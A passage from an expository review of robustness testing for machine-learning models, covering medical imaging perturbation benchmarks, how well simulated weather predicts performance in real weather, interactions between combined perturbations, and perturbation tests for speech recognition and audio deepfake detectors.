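In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) deliberately returned to basic tests. Their benchmark, MediMeta-C, applies the same seven perturbations (two noises, two blurs, brightness, contrast and pixelation) to five types of medical image. They criticize MedMNIST-C for using tests that are each specific to one type of imaging, for its low resolution, and for ignoring that medical images contain less fine detail than ordinary photographs. They argue that diverse perturbations on higher-resolution images better reflect clinical variety.

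The weakest part of Imam and colleagues' argument is their case against tests specific to medical imaging, because they never say what is wrong with them. A shared set of basic tests does let a tester compare types of imaging, and the image faults it imitates often have a medical cause. In MBZUAI's *When medical AI meets messy reality* (2025), Imam gives the example of a patient who moves slightly during a retinal scan and blurs the picture. Other choices are harder to defend, such as zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject, something that doesn't happen in a chest X-ray machine.

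MediMeta-C can't show whether the seven tests are enough, because it has no tests specific to medical images to compare them with. It also reports scores relative to those of a reference model, OpenAI's CLIP. On photographs of the retina, the medical model MedCLIP has a corruption error of 226.6, but it already scores 211.5 on undamaged images, so damage explains little of its high error. Several models were so inaccurate on undamaged images that damage could hardly make them worse. CLIP, for example, identified about 18% of blood cells correctly with or without damage.

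In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) reused the seven tests on a task where damaging the image changes the correct answer. They asked 16 models to rate image quality from 1 to 5, so a good model should give damaged images lower ratings. Pixelation lowered the ratings by 20.6% on average, but brightness lowered them by only 0.8%, which may be a failure on this task.

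### Harm and new information

All of these comparisons measure which kind of test lowers scores more, but the size of the drop doesn't fully determine how useful a test is. A mild test can be valuable if it exposes a weakness that no other test reveals. If every model that fails a harsh test has already failed on noise, the harsh test is redundant.

The MRI study by Mielcarz and colleagues has the clearest example. They applied seven artefacts to 95 brain scans from Nigeria and measured how far each one rearranged the images inside five medical encoders (networks that turn a scan into a list of numbers). One encoder, NeuroVFM, stayed stable under blur and contrast changes and was only slightly affected by noise, so a tester with only these basic tests would have called it robust. Ghosting also had little effect on it, but spikes, in which a burst of radio interference lays a single strong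 stripe pattern over the whole picture, affected it strongly.

The same artefacts ranked differently in a separate segmentation model. Mielcarz and colleagues compared the model's output on each degraded scan with its output on the clean scan. Ghosting did the most harm, lowering the Dice score from 0.79 at the mildest level to 0.69 at the strongest. MRI-type noise came second and spikes third, while the uneven field did little. They chose the artefact strengths by eye, which may explain part of the ranking. The uneven field also darkens the scan most in the corners, where there is no brain.

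*RobustMedSAM* offers a similar case on MRI scans of the prostate. SAM's Dice score was 0.639 without damage. Under the four basic perturbations it averaged about 0.61, a figure that follows from the published averages. The three MRI tests gave very different results:

| MRI test | SAM's Dice score |
|---|---|
| Rayleigh noise | 0.665 |
| Rician noise | 0.591 |
| Patient moves in steps | 0.453 |

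Two of the three MRI tests added little, and under one of them SAM did slightly better than on clean scans. The movement test revealed a serious weakness. SAM scored 0.453 on it, and the published spread of the scores rules out a result close to that on any of the basic tests. RobustSAM, a version of SAM trained on damaged everyday photographs to make it more robust, scored 0.464 on the movement test, so that training hardly helped.

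### The second part of the conjecture

The medical benchmarks support the expectation that task-specific tests need adjusting for a new use, though some must be built new. Uneven brightness on a sign corresponds to an uneven field in a scanner, and a sticker loosely corresponds to an air bubble or to the writing that a skin camera prints on its pictures. Ghosting and metal streaks have no counterpart on a road, so tests for them had to be built from the physics of the scanner.

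The benchmarks don't show that task-specific tests do more damage than basic tests as a group. In MedFM-Robust, the two kinds do about equal damage in segmentation, and basic tests do more in grounding and question answering. The argument for building task-specific tests comes from individual ones, such as spikes and stepwise movement, and it is hard to predict which will matter. A tester with a small budget should therefore run the basic tests first, then add a few artefacts with different physical causes instead of several versions of one.

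### A fair comparison

None of these studies set out to compare the two kinds of test on equal terms. A fair comparison would need one task, one set of images and several models, with every test run on every image. The researchers would also need to write down a rule for what counts as task-specific before running any tests, so that nobody could reclassify speckle or gamma afterwards.

The numbers have to be equal, because any extra test will find some extra failures. Suppose the group starts with eight basic tests and then adds either four more basic tests or four medical ones. Let $D$ be the lesions that the model still outlines correctly at every strength of the first eight tests. For an added group of tests $G$, the share of new failures is

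$$N_G = \frac{\text{number of lesions in } D \text{ that fail at least one test in } G}{\text{number of lesions in } D}$$

In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 lesions pass the first eight tests. Of those 700, the four extra basic tests catch 35 (5%) and the four medical tests catch 140 (20%), four times as many. Four tests are a small sample, so the group should repeat the calculation with different sets of four drawn from a longer list. It should also remove near-duplicates from both sets, since a fourth blur test would make the basic tests look worse than they are.

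Matching the tests' strengths is harder. Cui and colleagues relied on SSIM, which is too unreliable to use alone. It would be better to have a group of radiologists outline the same lesions, and to set each test's maximum strength at the point where their outlines get worse by a fixed amount, such as five points of overlap. If the model still fails on more lesions under the medical tests than under the basic ones at that setting, it has a weakness that the radiologists don't share.

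A hospital would also want the comparison at strengths its own scanners produce, such as the level that one scan in 20 exceeds. The results could easily differ from those at matched difficulty. For example, a spike test might reveal many missed lesions at matched difficulty but almost none at the strengths typical of a hospital whose scanner rarely produces spikes.

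## Checking the tests against real and combined conditions

A fog test uses software to add fog to a picture and normally changes nothing else. Real fog may coincide with dusk and a dirty lens. A model can therefore pass a whole battery and still fail in use, either because the software imitates fog badly or because several mild conditions together cause errors that none of them would cause alone.

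### Simulated and real weather

Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) checked how well synthetic perturbations imitate real conditions. They scored segmentation models trained on Cityscapes on two sets of street scenes. One was Cityscapes itself, altered with the 15 ImageNet-C perturbations at severity level 3. The other was ACDC, a set of 4,006 real photographs. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) collected them by driving around Switzerland in fog, rain and snow and at night, and kept only the stretches where the condition was intense. ACDC has the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, so the models could run on it without retraining.

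| Altered pictures | Real pictures | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 tests | ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

There is no row for rain because ImageNet-C has no rain test.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that altered pictures can reliably stand in for real ones when comparing models, and that researchers "do not need to go into the wild" to photograph bad weather. The average supports the first conclusion reasonably well, but the second is too strong when fog or darkness matters.

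The low figure for night is expected because the brightness test makes pictures brighter. The figure for fog may be low because the ImageNet-C fog ignores distance. It may also be partly due to chance, since the study lists only 26 combinations of architecture and backbone for Cityscapes. With so few models, the 95% range runs from about 0 to 0.65 for fog and from 0.72 to 0.94 for snow, so the gap between snow and fog is probably real.

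### Better models do better everywhere

The frost test tracks models' performance in real fog far better than the fog test does. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and real fog may look similar to a model. Strong models may also score well on nearly everything, so two tests could correlate without having anything in common. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports some correlation between segmentation models' scores on undamaged images and their worst scores under damage.

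A tester can adjust for this with a partial correlation. If $r_{sw}$ is the correlation between simulated and real weather, and $r_{sc}$ and $r_{wc}$ are the correlations of each with the score on clean images, then

$$r_{sw \cdot c} = \frac{r_{sw} - r_{sc}\, r_{wc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-r_{wc}^2)}}$$

Agnihotri and colleagues don't adjust for clean scores. If clean scores had a correlation of 0.6 with scores in both kinds of weather, the adjustment would reduce the 0.759 correlation to 0.62. It would fall to 0.33 if clean scores correlated at 0.8, and to about zero at 0.87.

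An older study of classifiers did make an adjustment of this kind, and most of the apparent transfer disappeared. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models. They fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts a model's accuracy on new, unaltered photographs from its ordinary accuracy. What they call effective robustness is the part that the curve doesn't explain:

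$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{new}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{ordinary}(f))$$

They also calculated effective robustness to simulated corruptions. It correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of photographs collected by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet. The correlation for adversarial attacks was −0.05.

This is weaker evidence against weather tests than it may seem. ImageNetV2 doesn't specifically feature fog or snow, and ordinary accuracy predicted the standard models' results on it almost perfectly, so other measures could add little to the prediction. Taori and colleagues also say that individual tests may predict results better than the average across tests. Brightness and Gaussian blur did, although models trained on those two changes gained no substantial robustness on new photographs. A year later, Laugros and colleagues balanced their tests across categories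 and got correlations near 0.8 with results on another set of real photographs.

For current models, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPE-Bench*, published enough scores to repeat the adjustment with actual weather. They asked 23 open-weight models multiple-choice questions about driving videos, some with simulated rain, snow, night or fog and others filmed in the real conditions. They also scored the models on undamaged versions of all their simulated videos, most of which show daily life rather than roads. Their scores give these correlations and averages across the 23 models:

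| Condition | Correlation, simulated with real | Correlation, undamaged with real | Mean accuracy, simulated | Mean accuracy, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.81 | 0.83 | 63% | 69% |
| Snow | 0.86 | 0.88 | 61% | 69% |
| Night | 0.82 | 0.85 | 66% | 72% |
| Fog | 0.87 | 0.89 | 64% | 80% |

In every condition, accuracy on undamaged videos predicted accuracy in real bad weather slightly better than accuracy in the matching simulated weather did. After the adjustment, the correlation between accuracy in simulated and real weather was between −0.01 and 0.06.

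The comparison slightly favours the undamaged score, which has less random error because it uses far more questions than any one weather test. Simulated weather may still provide some information of its own. But a correlation above 0.8 doesn't prove that it does, and the 0.759 for segmentation needs the same caution.

How much a model's general quality matters depends on the task. Among 26 crowd-counting models, Hasan and Peng found that accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict accuracy on altered ones. A tester who wants to rely on a published correlation should therefore look for the clean scores and adjust the correlation for them.

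### Rankings that reverse

Even when simulated and real scores correlate highly, the simulated scores can favor the wrong model in a particular pair. In He and colleagues' results, Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) beat Cosmos-Reason2 (32 billion) by 3.4 to 7.0 points in each simulated condition but lost by 5.2 to 7.4 points in each real one. The weather may not be the cause, because the real videos also show different scenes and come with different questions. Cosmos-Reason2 may be better at that kind of footage in any weather, and testing both models on clear-weather clips from the same sources would show whether it is.

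In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) compared two learned camera trackers, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, which work out a camera's path from its pictures. They tested both on altered versions of one drive. DPVO had the smaller position error in 30 of 43 comparisons under plain pixel changes, so someone who ran only those tests would have chosen it. But DROID-SLAM did better in all 33 comparisons under perturbations that take account of scene depth or imitate the camera more closely.

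They then looked at real drives, each matched with a pair of simulated effects:

| Real drive | Simulated stand-in | Better on the stand-in | Better on the real drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | rain with changed contrast | DROID-SLAM by 18.0 m | DROID-SLAM by 16.4 m |
| Winter morning | fog with changed contrast | DROID-SLAM by 2.3 m | DROID-SLAM by 5.2 m |
| Evening | brightness with changed contrast | DROID-SLAM by 5.5 m | DPVO by 10.9 m |

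Predicting the better tracker in two out of three cases is weak evidence, since random guessing would get at least two right half the time. The routes also differ, and the better tracker varied by route even on undamaged recordings. Still, the brightness test is again a poor substitute for darkness, as in segmentation. Thomas and colleagues list what the simple version leaves out, including headlights, automatic exposure and the longer blur of moving objects.

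They recommend a ladder of tests: simple pixel changes to cover many conditions cheaply, then depth-aware changes, and real recordings at the end.

### Correlation and the size of the loss

Suppose three models score 50, 60 and 70 on simulated rain and 20, 25 and 30 on real rain. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, even though each model scores less than half as high on real rain. Adding the same amount to every score in one set, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the correlation.

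In the video study, fog has the highest correlation of the four conditions, but the models averaged 64% on the simulation and 80% on real footage. Part of that gap must come from the different questions, and a tester couldn't see the gap from the correlation alone. This matters most when a model must meet a fixed minimum, such as the 90% accuracy in simulated heavy rain that BSI's trial audit required, because a ranking doesn't show whether a model would meet that minimum in real rain.

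Real-condition data don't isolate the weather completely either. When a model scores 20 points lower on ACDC than on Cityscapes, the streets and the camera have changed as well as the weather. ACDC pairs each image with one of the same place in clear daylight, and comparing the two avoids this problem. However, Sakaridis and colleagues mounted the camera in front of the windscreen for the clear and night drives and behind it for fog, rain and snow, so the loss measured in those three conditions includes the effect of the glass.

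Training on simulated videos can also raise a model's simulated score while lowering its real one. When He and colleagues trained a model on their simulated videos with large steps, going from half a pass through the data to two passes raised its simulated score from 85.7% to 87.4% but lowered its real score from 77.8% to 75.0%. With gentler training, the same videos raised real accuracy from 76.7% to 81.1%. Training on simulated weather can therefore improve a model's real accuracy, but once a developer has trained on it heavily, further gains on the simulated test may not carry over to real weather.

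### Two changes at once

The evening stand-in in the tracking study combined two effects, and the combination mattered. Brightness alone favoured DPVO at every tested strength, and so did contrast alone. Both together favoured DROID-SLAM at every strength. (The single tests happened to agree with the real evening drive, so a combined test isn't automatically the more realistic one.)

Berghoff and colleagues give a simpler example from traffic signs. One of their models scored 94.7% for robustness when they shifted the signs, 93.0% when they scaled them and 85.5% when they did both. They note that the combined score is 7.5 points below the lower of the two single scores. Some of that drop would occur even if shifting and scaling did not interact, because a sign that fails either single test also counts as a failure of the combined test.

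If failing one test made a sign neither more nor less likely to fail the other, the share that passes both separately would be

$$0.947 \times 0.930 \approx 0.881$$

or 88.1%. The failures may overlap more or less than that, but there are limits. At most 5.3% of signs fail the shift test and 7.0% fail the scaling test. Even if no sign fails both, at least

$$100 - 5.3 - 7.0 = 87.7\%$$

pass both. The combined score is 85.5%, so at least 2.2% of the signs survive every shift and every scaling but fail when the two come together. At the other extreme, every sign that passes scaling also passes shifting. Then 93.0% pass both, and 7.5% fail only under the combination. The true figure lies between 2.2% and 7.5%, with 2.6% if the failures are independent.

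If the group used all 12,630 test pictures, 2.2% is about 270 signs that no single test would have caught. The derivation needs four assumptions:

- All three scores come from the same model.
- They come from the same pictures.
- The combined test uses the same ranges as the single tests, including no shift and no scaling.
- The searches in the single tests did not miss failures that the combined search found.

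The last is the least certain, because if the combined search happened to try a harmful shift that the single search skipped, a failure caused by the shift alone would look like an interaction.

A likely cause is that the edge of the picture cuts off part of the sign. A sign may stay fully in view after a shift or an enlargement alone, but lose a corner when both are applied. If the missing corner held a digit, no model could read the sign, so the tester should exclude that combination instead of counting it as a failure.

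Weather conditions also interact for physical reasons. *Beyond Additive Composition* (2026), a paper on image restoration, compares images with haze, with snow and with both. It reports that the combined effect is not the sum of the separate effects, either in the pixels or in a network's internal representation. Adding the performance losses from a haze test and a snow test therefore gives only a rough estimate of the loss when both are present.

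### Choosing combinations

The number of possible combinations grows fast, partly because the order of perturbations matters. Blurring a noisy picture smooths the noise, but noise added after blurring stays sharp. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) starts from only six perturbations at one strength each, which make 30 ordered pairs and 1,950 ordered combinations of two to six. Its experiments used 160 of these combinations.

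A tester can begin with combinations that share a cause. At night a camera often lengthens its exposure and amplifies the signal, so darkness, motion blur and noise tend to occur together. *SpaceDG* (2026), a benchmark for spatial reasoning, uses such recipes, including haze over a long distance and motion blur with poor focus. Each recipe applies one main problem at its usual strength and the others more mildly. This is sensible because several effects at full strength can easily hide the object. Across six recipes, the untrained base model averaged 37.0% accuracy.

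### Predicting triples from pairs

Three perturbations, each either absent or applied at one of five strengths, give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 settings, even if the order of applying them doesn't matter. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) present a tool that tests the simpler settings and predicts the results for the rest.

1. The tester chooses the perturbations and their strengths.
2. The tool runs the model on undamaged inputs (one setting), on every single perturbation (15 settings) and on every pair (75). For each input it records whether the answer was right.
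3. A statistical check compares the pairs with what independence predicts. If one perturbation leaves 90% of answers correct and another 80%, independence predicts 72% for both.
4. A random forest learns from the recorded answers and predicts the 125 triples. This is a group of decision trees, each of which asks a chain of questions such as "is the blur above level 2?", and the forest combines their estimates.
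5. The tester asks for the predicted accuracy in any region, for example strong blur with weak contrast.

The check in step 3 adds up the squared gaps between the measured share $\hat r$ and the predicted share $r$ over all settings, each divided by the variation that chance would produce with $N$ inputs:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\hat r - r)^2}{r(1-r)/N}$$

If the predicted accuracy is 72% and the model gets 66% of 1,000 inputs right, the gap is more than four standard errors, so it is not credible that the two conditions have independent effects. When the effects look independent, a tester can multiply the results for the single conditions instead of using the random forest.

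Multiplying the scores is flawed because the tool's score counts inputs that the model gets wrong even without damage. One model that Arif and colleagues tested, a driving-scene detector, is 82.2% accurate on undamaged pictures. Two perturbations that do nothing would leave it at 82.2%, whether applied alone or together, but multiplying the scores would predict 67.6% for the pair. The check would then show a false interaction between two harmless changes. Counting only inputs that the model gets right without damage, as Berghoff and colleagues do, removes the problem.

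Arif and colleagues tried the tool on four image tasks and one text task. One task used the same German traffic signs, with darkening, video coding errors and blur. They ran all 216 settings for each task to learn the true results. The error averaged over regions stayed below 7%, and more than 90% of the individual predictions were within 10 points of the true result.

That last figure overstates the tool's accuracy because the forest was trained on 91 of the 216 settings. If all the errors above 10 points fell on the triples, they affected up to 17% of the triples. Where all three perturbations were at level 3 or above, predictions were off by up to 10.9 points on average. The group also chose the forest's settings using results on real triples, which a tester with a new task wouldn't have.

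Skipping the triples avoids 58% of the model runs. The tool also stops a test early once its result settles, which brought the total reduction to between 62% and 83% on the four image tasks but avoided no further runs on the text task. With four perturbations, testing only singles and pairs avoids a larger share of the runs, since they make up only 171 of 1,296 settings.

Some effects appear only when three conditions are combined, so tests of pairs can't detect them. Arif and colleagues suggest running a modest number of triples when a tester suspects such an effect, and these are worth running anyway to check the forest's predictions. Their tool predicts the share of correct answers at each setting, not which inputs fail. The robustness score counts an input only if it is answered correctly at every setting, so it can't be calculated from these predictions. The lowest predicted accuracy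 gives at best a rough upper limit on the score.

A larger battery of eight perturbations, each at five strengths, needs 741 settings to cover singles and pairs, and another 7,000 to cover triples. A tester would probably do better to run the tool on three or four perturbations that occur together than on all eight.

### A minimum check with real-condition data

A predicted triple is still a prediction about software effects, so the tester should compare a transferred battery with a small set of real inputs before anyone relies on it. ACDC can't supply those inputs for combined conditions, because Sakaridis and colleagues recorded one condition at a time and left out combinations such as rain at night.

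For a traffic sign model, a workable version needs three conditions: the one that would do the most harm, the one where the model scored lowest in the battery, and one combination that drivers often meet. The tester then does the following for each.

1. Photograph about 200 signs in the real condition and again in clear daylight, with the camera that the finished system will use. ACDC's pictures from one drive are at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart, which is a good rule for avoiding near-copies.
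2. Apply the simulated condition to the clear pictures, at the strength measured on site.
3. Run the model on all three sets, along with any other models under consideration.
4. Compare the losses, the order of the models and the individual signs that each condition makes the model misread.

Using the same signs removes most of the differences that complicate the published comparisons. In an invented example, a model reads 180 of 200 signs correctly in clear weather. In real rain it fails on 30 of those but correctly reads 4 that it had missed, a net loss of 13 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 8 to 18. If simulated rain lowers accuracy by 12 points, the two losses agree as far as this sample can show. If it lowers accuracy by only 3, the simulated rain is too mild or of the wrong kind.

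Simulated and real rain can cause the same size of loss by coincidence, so it also matters whether the model misreads the same signs in both. Suppose it misreads 28 of the 180 signs in simulated rain. If these errors were unrelated to the errors in real rain, about 5 of the 28 would also be among the 30 signs it misreads in real rain. An overlap of 20 would be good evidence that the test finds the weaknesses that real rain exposes.

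| Result for one condition | Reasonable use of the simulated test |
|---|---|
| Similar loss, mostly the same signs | compare models and check them against a limit |
| Different loss, same order of models | compare models only, after adjusting the strength if possible |
| Different order, or hardly any shared failures | rebuild the test and rely on real pictures until then |

When there are only two or three models, their order is the weakest of these signs, for the same reason as with the two trackers.

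Other tasks need some changes. Pedestrians and cars move between visits, so each picture needs its own annotation, and testers cannot compare results object by object as they can with signs. Annotation can also be slow, and Sakaridis and colleagues report 3.3 hours per picture for complete masks, or 660 hours for 200 pictures. A tester could mark only the pedestrians, or accept a smaller sample and a wider range. Their annotators first marked what they could identify in the bad-weather picture, then used the clear picture and the video to fill in the rest. This lets a tester score visible and hidden areas separately, to distinguish misses in plain view from misses in areas that no person could make out.

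Developers should not train on the real pictures or use them to choose settings. If a developer does use them to repair the model, the tester needs new pictures for the next round.

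## Applying the method to sound

Berghoff and colleagues only suggested that their method might extend to sound. Part of it was already routine in speech recognition. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted in 2019 that speech researchers paid more attention to street noise, chatter and wind than to adversarial attacks. But most speech benchmarks covered only one or a few kinds of disturbance. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) is a broader battery of 114 scenarios, most of them perturbations at four severity levels.

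A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, each between −1 and 1. Speech recordings usually have 16,000 samples per second. Software can add to these numbers, multiply them or set them to zero, much as it can with pixels.

### Counterparts of the image tests

| Image test | Audio counterpart | What the tester varies | Weak point of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | added noise | ratio of speech to noise | pauses distort the ratio |
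| Brightness | loudness | volume | high volume cuts off the peaks |
| Blur | low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies | cut-off frequency | some consonants suffer far more than vowels |
| Colour depth | fewer bits per sample | number of bits | adds a hiss or crackle |
| JPEG compression | audio codec, such as MP3 | bit rate | some codecs rebuild the voice with a neural network |
| Occlusion | dropouts | share of the recording that is silent | whole words can vanish |

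The loudness test needs new settings. Shah and colleagues multiply the samples by 10 to 40. Speech often has a root-mean-square amplitude of about 0.10, so even a factor of 10 raises it to about 1.0. Software normally cuts off samples beyond −1 and 1, so this tests distortion. To imitate someone speaking more quietly or more loudly, a tester could halve and double the volume.

Dropout tests with similar names can do different things. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, a 2026 study of nine speech recognisers, inserts silence at a random point, which makes the recording longer. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2025) also has a "silence insertion" test, but it replaces 10% to 50% of the recording with silence. Only the second test removes speech, and no model can reliably transcribe a deleted telephone number.

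Shorter gaps are safer because they are less likely to remove a whole word. *AnchorPrompt* (2026), a paper on making audio language models more robust, silences pieces of 100 milliseconds. At 150 words a minute, a word takes about 400 milliseconds, so one gap usually leaves most of it intact. The paper counts a refusal as the right output when the whole recording is silent or when the noise is ten times the amplitude of the speech, though it acknowledges that a correct answer may still be possible in the noisy case.

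### Adding noise at a chosen ratio

Testers describe noise by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels (dB). With $A_s$ for the effective amplitude of the speech and $A_n$ for that of the noise,

$$SNR = 20\log_{10}\frac{A_s}{A_n}$$

Speech at 0.10 and noise at 0.05 give $20\log_{10} 2$, or about 6 dB. To reach a chosen ratio, the tester multiplies the noise $n$ by a factor $\alpha$ before adding it to the speech $s$:

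$$x = s + \alpha n, \qquad \alpha = \frac{A_s}{A_n}\,10^{-SNR/20}$$

For 10 dB the factor is $2 \times 10^{-0.5} \approx 0.63$, which lowers the noise from 0.05 to about 0.032. For 0 dB, where speech and noise are equally strong, the factor is 2. *ASR Under Noise* (2025), a study of Sundanese and Javanese speech recognition, uses an equivalent formula and covers −20 to 20 dB.

Pauses in a recording affect its signal-to-noise ratio. If somebody speaks for only half of the recording, the effective amplitude over the whole file is about 30% lower than during the speech. A ratio of 10 dB over the whole file is then 13 dB while the person is talking. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for speech recognition at a distance, avoids this problem by measuring the ratio only while the speaker is active.

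Published settings aren't always clear enough to copy. Shah and colleagues give 10 to 40 dB for background noise in their text, but their list of levels runs from 30 to 0 dB. The list also has filter cut-offs of up to 3,000 kHz, where they must mean hertz. In *RSA-Bench*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) mix one to four recorded noises into each clip. They describe scaling every noise to the strength of the speech, which would give about 0 dB with one noise and −6 dB with four. But they also say they fixed the scaling factor at 1, which would leave each noise at its original volume.

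### Rooms, voices and speed

Reverberation is the sound that lingers in a room because walls and furniture reflect it. A room's impulse response $h$ is what a microphone would record after one very short click: the click itself, then a dense series of fading echoes. Every sample of speech $s$ produces its own copy of this series, and the microphone records the sum:

$$y(t) = \sum_{\tau} h(\tau)\, s(t-\tau)$$

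This operation is called convolution. In a hypothetical room with a single echo that arrives 100 milliseconds late and half as strong, each moment of the recording contains the current sound plus the sound from 100 milliseconds earlier at half strength.

The usual measure of reverberation strength is the reverberation time, which is how long the sound takes to fall by 60 dB, or to a thousandth of its amplitude. Saini and colleagues used one office in three states, with reverberation times of about 0.9 seconds with bare brick walls, 0.6 with furniture and 0.3 with sound-absorbing panels. If the sound fades evenly, then after 0.2 seconds, when the next syllable is already arriving, a syllable still has about a fifth of its amplitude in the bare room and a hundredth with the panels.

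Reverberation is a convolution, like image blur, but blur normally spreads a pixel over its near neighbours, while reverberation lays old speech over new speech, which is closer to ghosting in an MRI scan. Reverberation also makes a recording longer and can change its loudness, so *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) cuts each clip back to its original length and restores its original effective amplitude. The paper also warns that reverberation can carry part of a word past the interval in which the software silences it. To imitate a bad connection, a tester should add reverberation first and dropouts afterwards, since they occur in that order.

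Overlapping speakers have no close counterpart in images either. A solid object in a photograph hides what is behind it, but two voices add together and both may remain audible. At 0 dB the two voices are equally strong, so the tester has to specify which speaker the system should transcribe.

Pitch and tempo can change separately. A tempo change alters the duration and keeps the pitch, while playing a recording faster alters both. If the transcript includes time stamps, they have to move with the sound, just as bounding boxes move with an image. At double tempo, a word that began at ten seconds begins at five.

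### The same change on different tasks

*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) defines robustness as reliable behaviour while the meaning relevant to the task stays the same. Which meaning is relevant differs a good deal between audio tasks:

| Change | Transcription | Another task |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pitch | same words | speaker identification: no agreed answer once the voice sounds like someone else's |
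| Faster tempo | same words | emotion recognition: calm speech may now sound agitated |
| Added traffic | same words | scene recognition: a park may now sound like a street |
| Added second voice | same words, if the system should follow the first speaker | counting speakers: one more |

Whether a pitch-shift test carries over depends as much on the size of the shift as on the task. Shah and colleagues shift pitch by a quarter of an octave to a full octave, which moves a 120-hertz voice to 143 hertz at the mildest level and 240 at the strongest. A human listener can still understand the words, but a bank that identifies customers by voice might want its system to reject the altered recording as a disguise. A tester of such a system would therefore keep only shifts small enough to come from faulty equipment. None of the benchmarks discussed here measures how pitch shifts affect speaker identification,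 so the safe range is unknown.

In some audio tasks, the correct answer depends on the background sound. One task in *SCENEBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistive and industrial uses, asks models about the sounds behind the speech, so adding traffic noise would change the question. *AudioJudge* (2025), which uses audio models to grade speech, similarly excluded from its noise test the tasks that depend on more than the words, because noise could change their labels.

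### Scoring a transcript

The standard measure is the word error rate (WER). Software finds the fewest changes that turn the correct transcript into the model's transcript and counts substituted words $S$, deleted words $D$ and inserted words $I$. With $N$ words in the correct transcript,

$$WER = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

If someone says "turn left at the next junction" and the model writes "turn left at next function now", it has deleted "the", replaced "junction" and inserted "now". That is three errors in six words, an error rate of 50%. The rate can exceed 100% because there is no limit on insertions, and models sometimes output long passages that nobody said when the sound is poor.

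The speech benchmarks report averages rather than worst-case robustness scores. A worst-case score for transcripts needs a tolerance, as one for boxes does. The tester could count a clip as correct if its word error rate stays at or below 10% at every strength. This rule could still pass a transcript with one wrong digit in a dose of medicine, so some uses need a separate check of numbers and names.

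### Speech recognisers

Shah and colleagues measure how much each perturbation raises the word error rate. To combine perturbations, they divide the rise by an estimate of lost sound quality, which plays the role that AlexNet's errors play in ImageNet-C. These are some of their results for English:

| Condition | Canary-1B | Whisper large |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech (word error rate) | 6.0% | 8.0% |
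| Recorded background noise (adjusted rise) | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| White noise (adjusted rise) | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Echo and reverberation (adjusted rise) | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| Special effects, including pitch and speed (adjusted rise) | 15.0 | 2.8 |

Canary and Whisper are about equally robust to noise, and Canary is better on clean speech. But Whisper is far more robust to reverberation and special effects. A tester who carried over only the tests with an image counterpart would have missed this difference.

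The adjustment has a flaw similar to SSIM's trouble with shifted images. One of the two quality-estimation programs gives nearly the same damage score for the smallest rise in pitch (85.7) as for the largest (86.3). The other gives 32.2 and 45.9. Because the combined estimate is high, a rise in errors under the mildest pitch increase counts less than half as much as the same rise under one of the mild background noises. Canary's weakness still shows up, but a smaller one might not. For echo, the estimated damage falls slightly as the delay grows, so the higher levels of that test aren't clearly harder.

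Distance also separates recognisers that look alike on clean speech. Saini and colleagues recorded 15 people in an echo-free chamber, then used software to place their voices and various noises in 14 simulated rooms. These are the word error rates of the 15 leading systems:

| Condition | Average | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech, close up | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| In a room, 14 dB or more | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
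| In a room, 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| In a room, −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |

A moving speaker added only one to three points on average. Saini and colleagues keep the recordings private so that developers can't train on them, which addresses one of the doubts about image models trained on web data.

### Deepfake detectors

An audio deepfake detector decides whether a voice is real or machine-made. Li and colleagues tested ten detectors on 18 perturbations, using a dataset on which nearly all of them were almost perfect when the audio was unaltered. They concentrated on perturbation strengths at which a program predicted that people would still rate the sound at least 3 out of 5. Most detectors performed well on noisy audio but worse when the pitch or tempo was altered or the audio was compressed, especially by neural codecs.

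The correct answer is less obvious here than for transcription. A neural codec turns speech into a short code and then generates the sound again from that code. If a phone network does this to a real caller's voice, the detector should still label it "real", even though a neural network produced the sound. Software that shifts the pitch of a real voice may also leave traces like those in a fake. A social media site might want a warning about such a recording, while a radio archive might not. Li and colleagues keep the original labels, so some of the errors they count could be defensible answers.

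High-pass filters, which remove low frequencies, harmed the detectors more than low-pass filters did. This suggests that low frequencies matter more, so Li and colleagues seem to have it backwards when they take the result as a sign that many detectors rely on high frequencies.

Compression is still hard for newer detectors. *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that codecs are among the most difficult perturbations for every method it tested. Real calls also combine compression with dropouts. When *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combined several codecs with different rates of data loss, three detectors became significantly less reliable. Results from different groups are hard to compare because the field has no shared test protocol, as *Toward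 Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) points out.

### Audio language models

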